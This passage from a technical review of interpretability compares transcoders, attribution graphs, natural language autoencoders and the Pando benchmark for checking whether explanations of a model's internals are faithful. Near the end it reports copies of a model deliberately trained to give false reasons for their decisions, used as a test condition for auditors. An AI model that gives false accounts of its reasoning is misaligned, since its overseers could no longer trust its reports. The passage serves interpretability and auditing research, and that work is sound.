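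An ordinary surrogate has to match only the network's outputs, but a transcoder also has to match what happens at each layer. This rules out many functions that would match only the outputs. The drawback is that transcoders are large. The largest one for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and the one for Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the small model's MLPs at once, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. That is a fairly good result, because there are thousands of possible tokens and the test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up, since each later transcoder receives inputs that earlier ones have distorted.

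Agreement can be much higher on narrower material. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from a few specific memory tasks. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to an image generator. With all 32 MLPs replaced, the generator produced pictures with the same overall composition and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges differed.

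### Exact agreement on a single prompt

A replacement model that is wrong half the time is a weak basis for explanation, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt they study. They add each transcoder's error back to its output and fix the attention patterns at their original values. These corrections make the local model's outputs match the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence of fidelity. If a surrogate gives an applicant a probability of 0.7 and the network gives 0.9, adding 0.2 to the surrogate's output makes them agree about that applicant but doesn't show whether they would agree about the next one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the given input because the error terms are specific to it.

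People read an *attribution graph*, which shows how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to the output. When Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features related to Texas before it answers "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the original model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that such a graph is primarily an explanation of the substitute model. They accept that the intervention is a partly independent check, because the original model produces the answer, but point out that the changed features still belong to the transcoder.

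Broader tests give mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of removing it in the original model. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged much more after several layers. The graphs can also miss the important step altogether:

- Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can't explain why the model looked at one word and not another. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to option B, but not how it knew that 1945 was correct.
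- For a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the model's refusal came from.
- Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and people have to group the features by hand.

### Do the features exist in the original model?

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs through a different computation. Cross-layer features make this more likely, because an early feature can write directly to later layers and skip the steps in between. When the small model completed an analogy about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, but the cross-layer version left this out. Its graph is shorter and easier to read, but it is wrong if these features do reinforce one another in the original model.

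Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoder features with the individual neurons of the MLPs they imitate. Across 13 publicly available transcoders, a substantial share (often about half or more) of the features active in later layers closely matched single neurons. The other features were less likely to reappear in a second training run. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of those also matched a neuron. In one with a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match. The features that matched neurons also reflected how the MLP responds to small changes in its input better than the other features did.

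Shabalin and Piotrowski then built a replacement model from neurons, keeping only the most active ones in each layer and training a linear correction. This model matched the original's next-token probabilities more closely than the transcoders did, although it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. So part of what transcoders learn apparently has little effect on what the model does. The result also qualifies Frosst and Hinton's advice to give up on individual units. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, though less so at lower ones. Transcoders were much better at representing specific two-word phrases.

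One proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the MLP's rate of change as well as its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as Jacobian matching. This should make the transcoder and the MLP respond similarly to small changes in input, though they could still work differently internally.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, use English sentences as the readable variables. One copy of the model describes an activation, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description. The reconstructions capture about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Šekrst and Geld object that successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. A description could do that and still be wrong about what the activation does.

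### Tests on models with a known rule

Nobody knows the true rule that an ordinary language model follows, so explanations can't be checked against it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to follow known rules. Each rule was a random decision tree, one to four questions deep, that used ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. The copies followed their trees at least 95% of the time.

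Another language model, GPT-5.1, then tried to infer each rule from ten random inputs and the copy's decisions on them, either alone or with the output of one explanation method. GPT-4.1 applied the proposed rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows how often the results matched the copy's decisions, and how well the proposed rule identified the right fields (an F1 score out of 100). These copies had learned to give decisions without reasons.

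| Information besides the ten examples | Decisions matched | Fields identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4 |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 73.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 63.2 |
| Words read from activations (logit lens) | 74.6% | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3% | 60.2 |

The only methods that helped were gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each field, and relevance patching, a related method. Both were much better at finding the right fields than at predicting decisions, because a rule also needs the right thresholds. With trees four questions deep, even relevance patching led to only 60.8% agreement. Zhong and colleagues found that relevance patching scores depended mostly on whether a field was part of the rule, while logit lens scores depended mainly on which field it was, regardless of whether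 the model used it for the decision.

Zhong and colleagues also trained some copies to give true reasons for their decisions and others to give false reasons that named irrelevant fields. Reading the true reasons raised agreement to 81.8%, higher than with any method that uses the model's internals. Reading the false ones lowered it to 73.1%, slightly below the score for the examples alone.

Transcoders may have done poorly partly because Zhong and colleagues used ready-made ones for Gemma 2, which may not have captured what the copies learned in further training. Pando also doesn't contradict the J-Miner results, where words read from activations were very useful. J-Miner chose its variables using over a thousand of the classifier's decisions, and it worked with raw text that had no readable fields. In Pando the fields were readable from the start, so translating activations into words added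 little.

An ordinary surrogate did fairly well. Without using the models' internals, the program searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combined their votes. It matched 77.1% of decisions, more than circuit tracing and nearly as many as gradients. The rule was known to be a tree, which gave the program an advantage it would not have with a real language model. But it had only ten examples, and an auditor who can submit thousands of inputs with readable fields could fit and test a much better tree.
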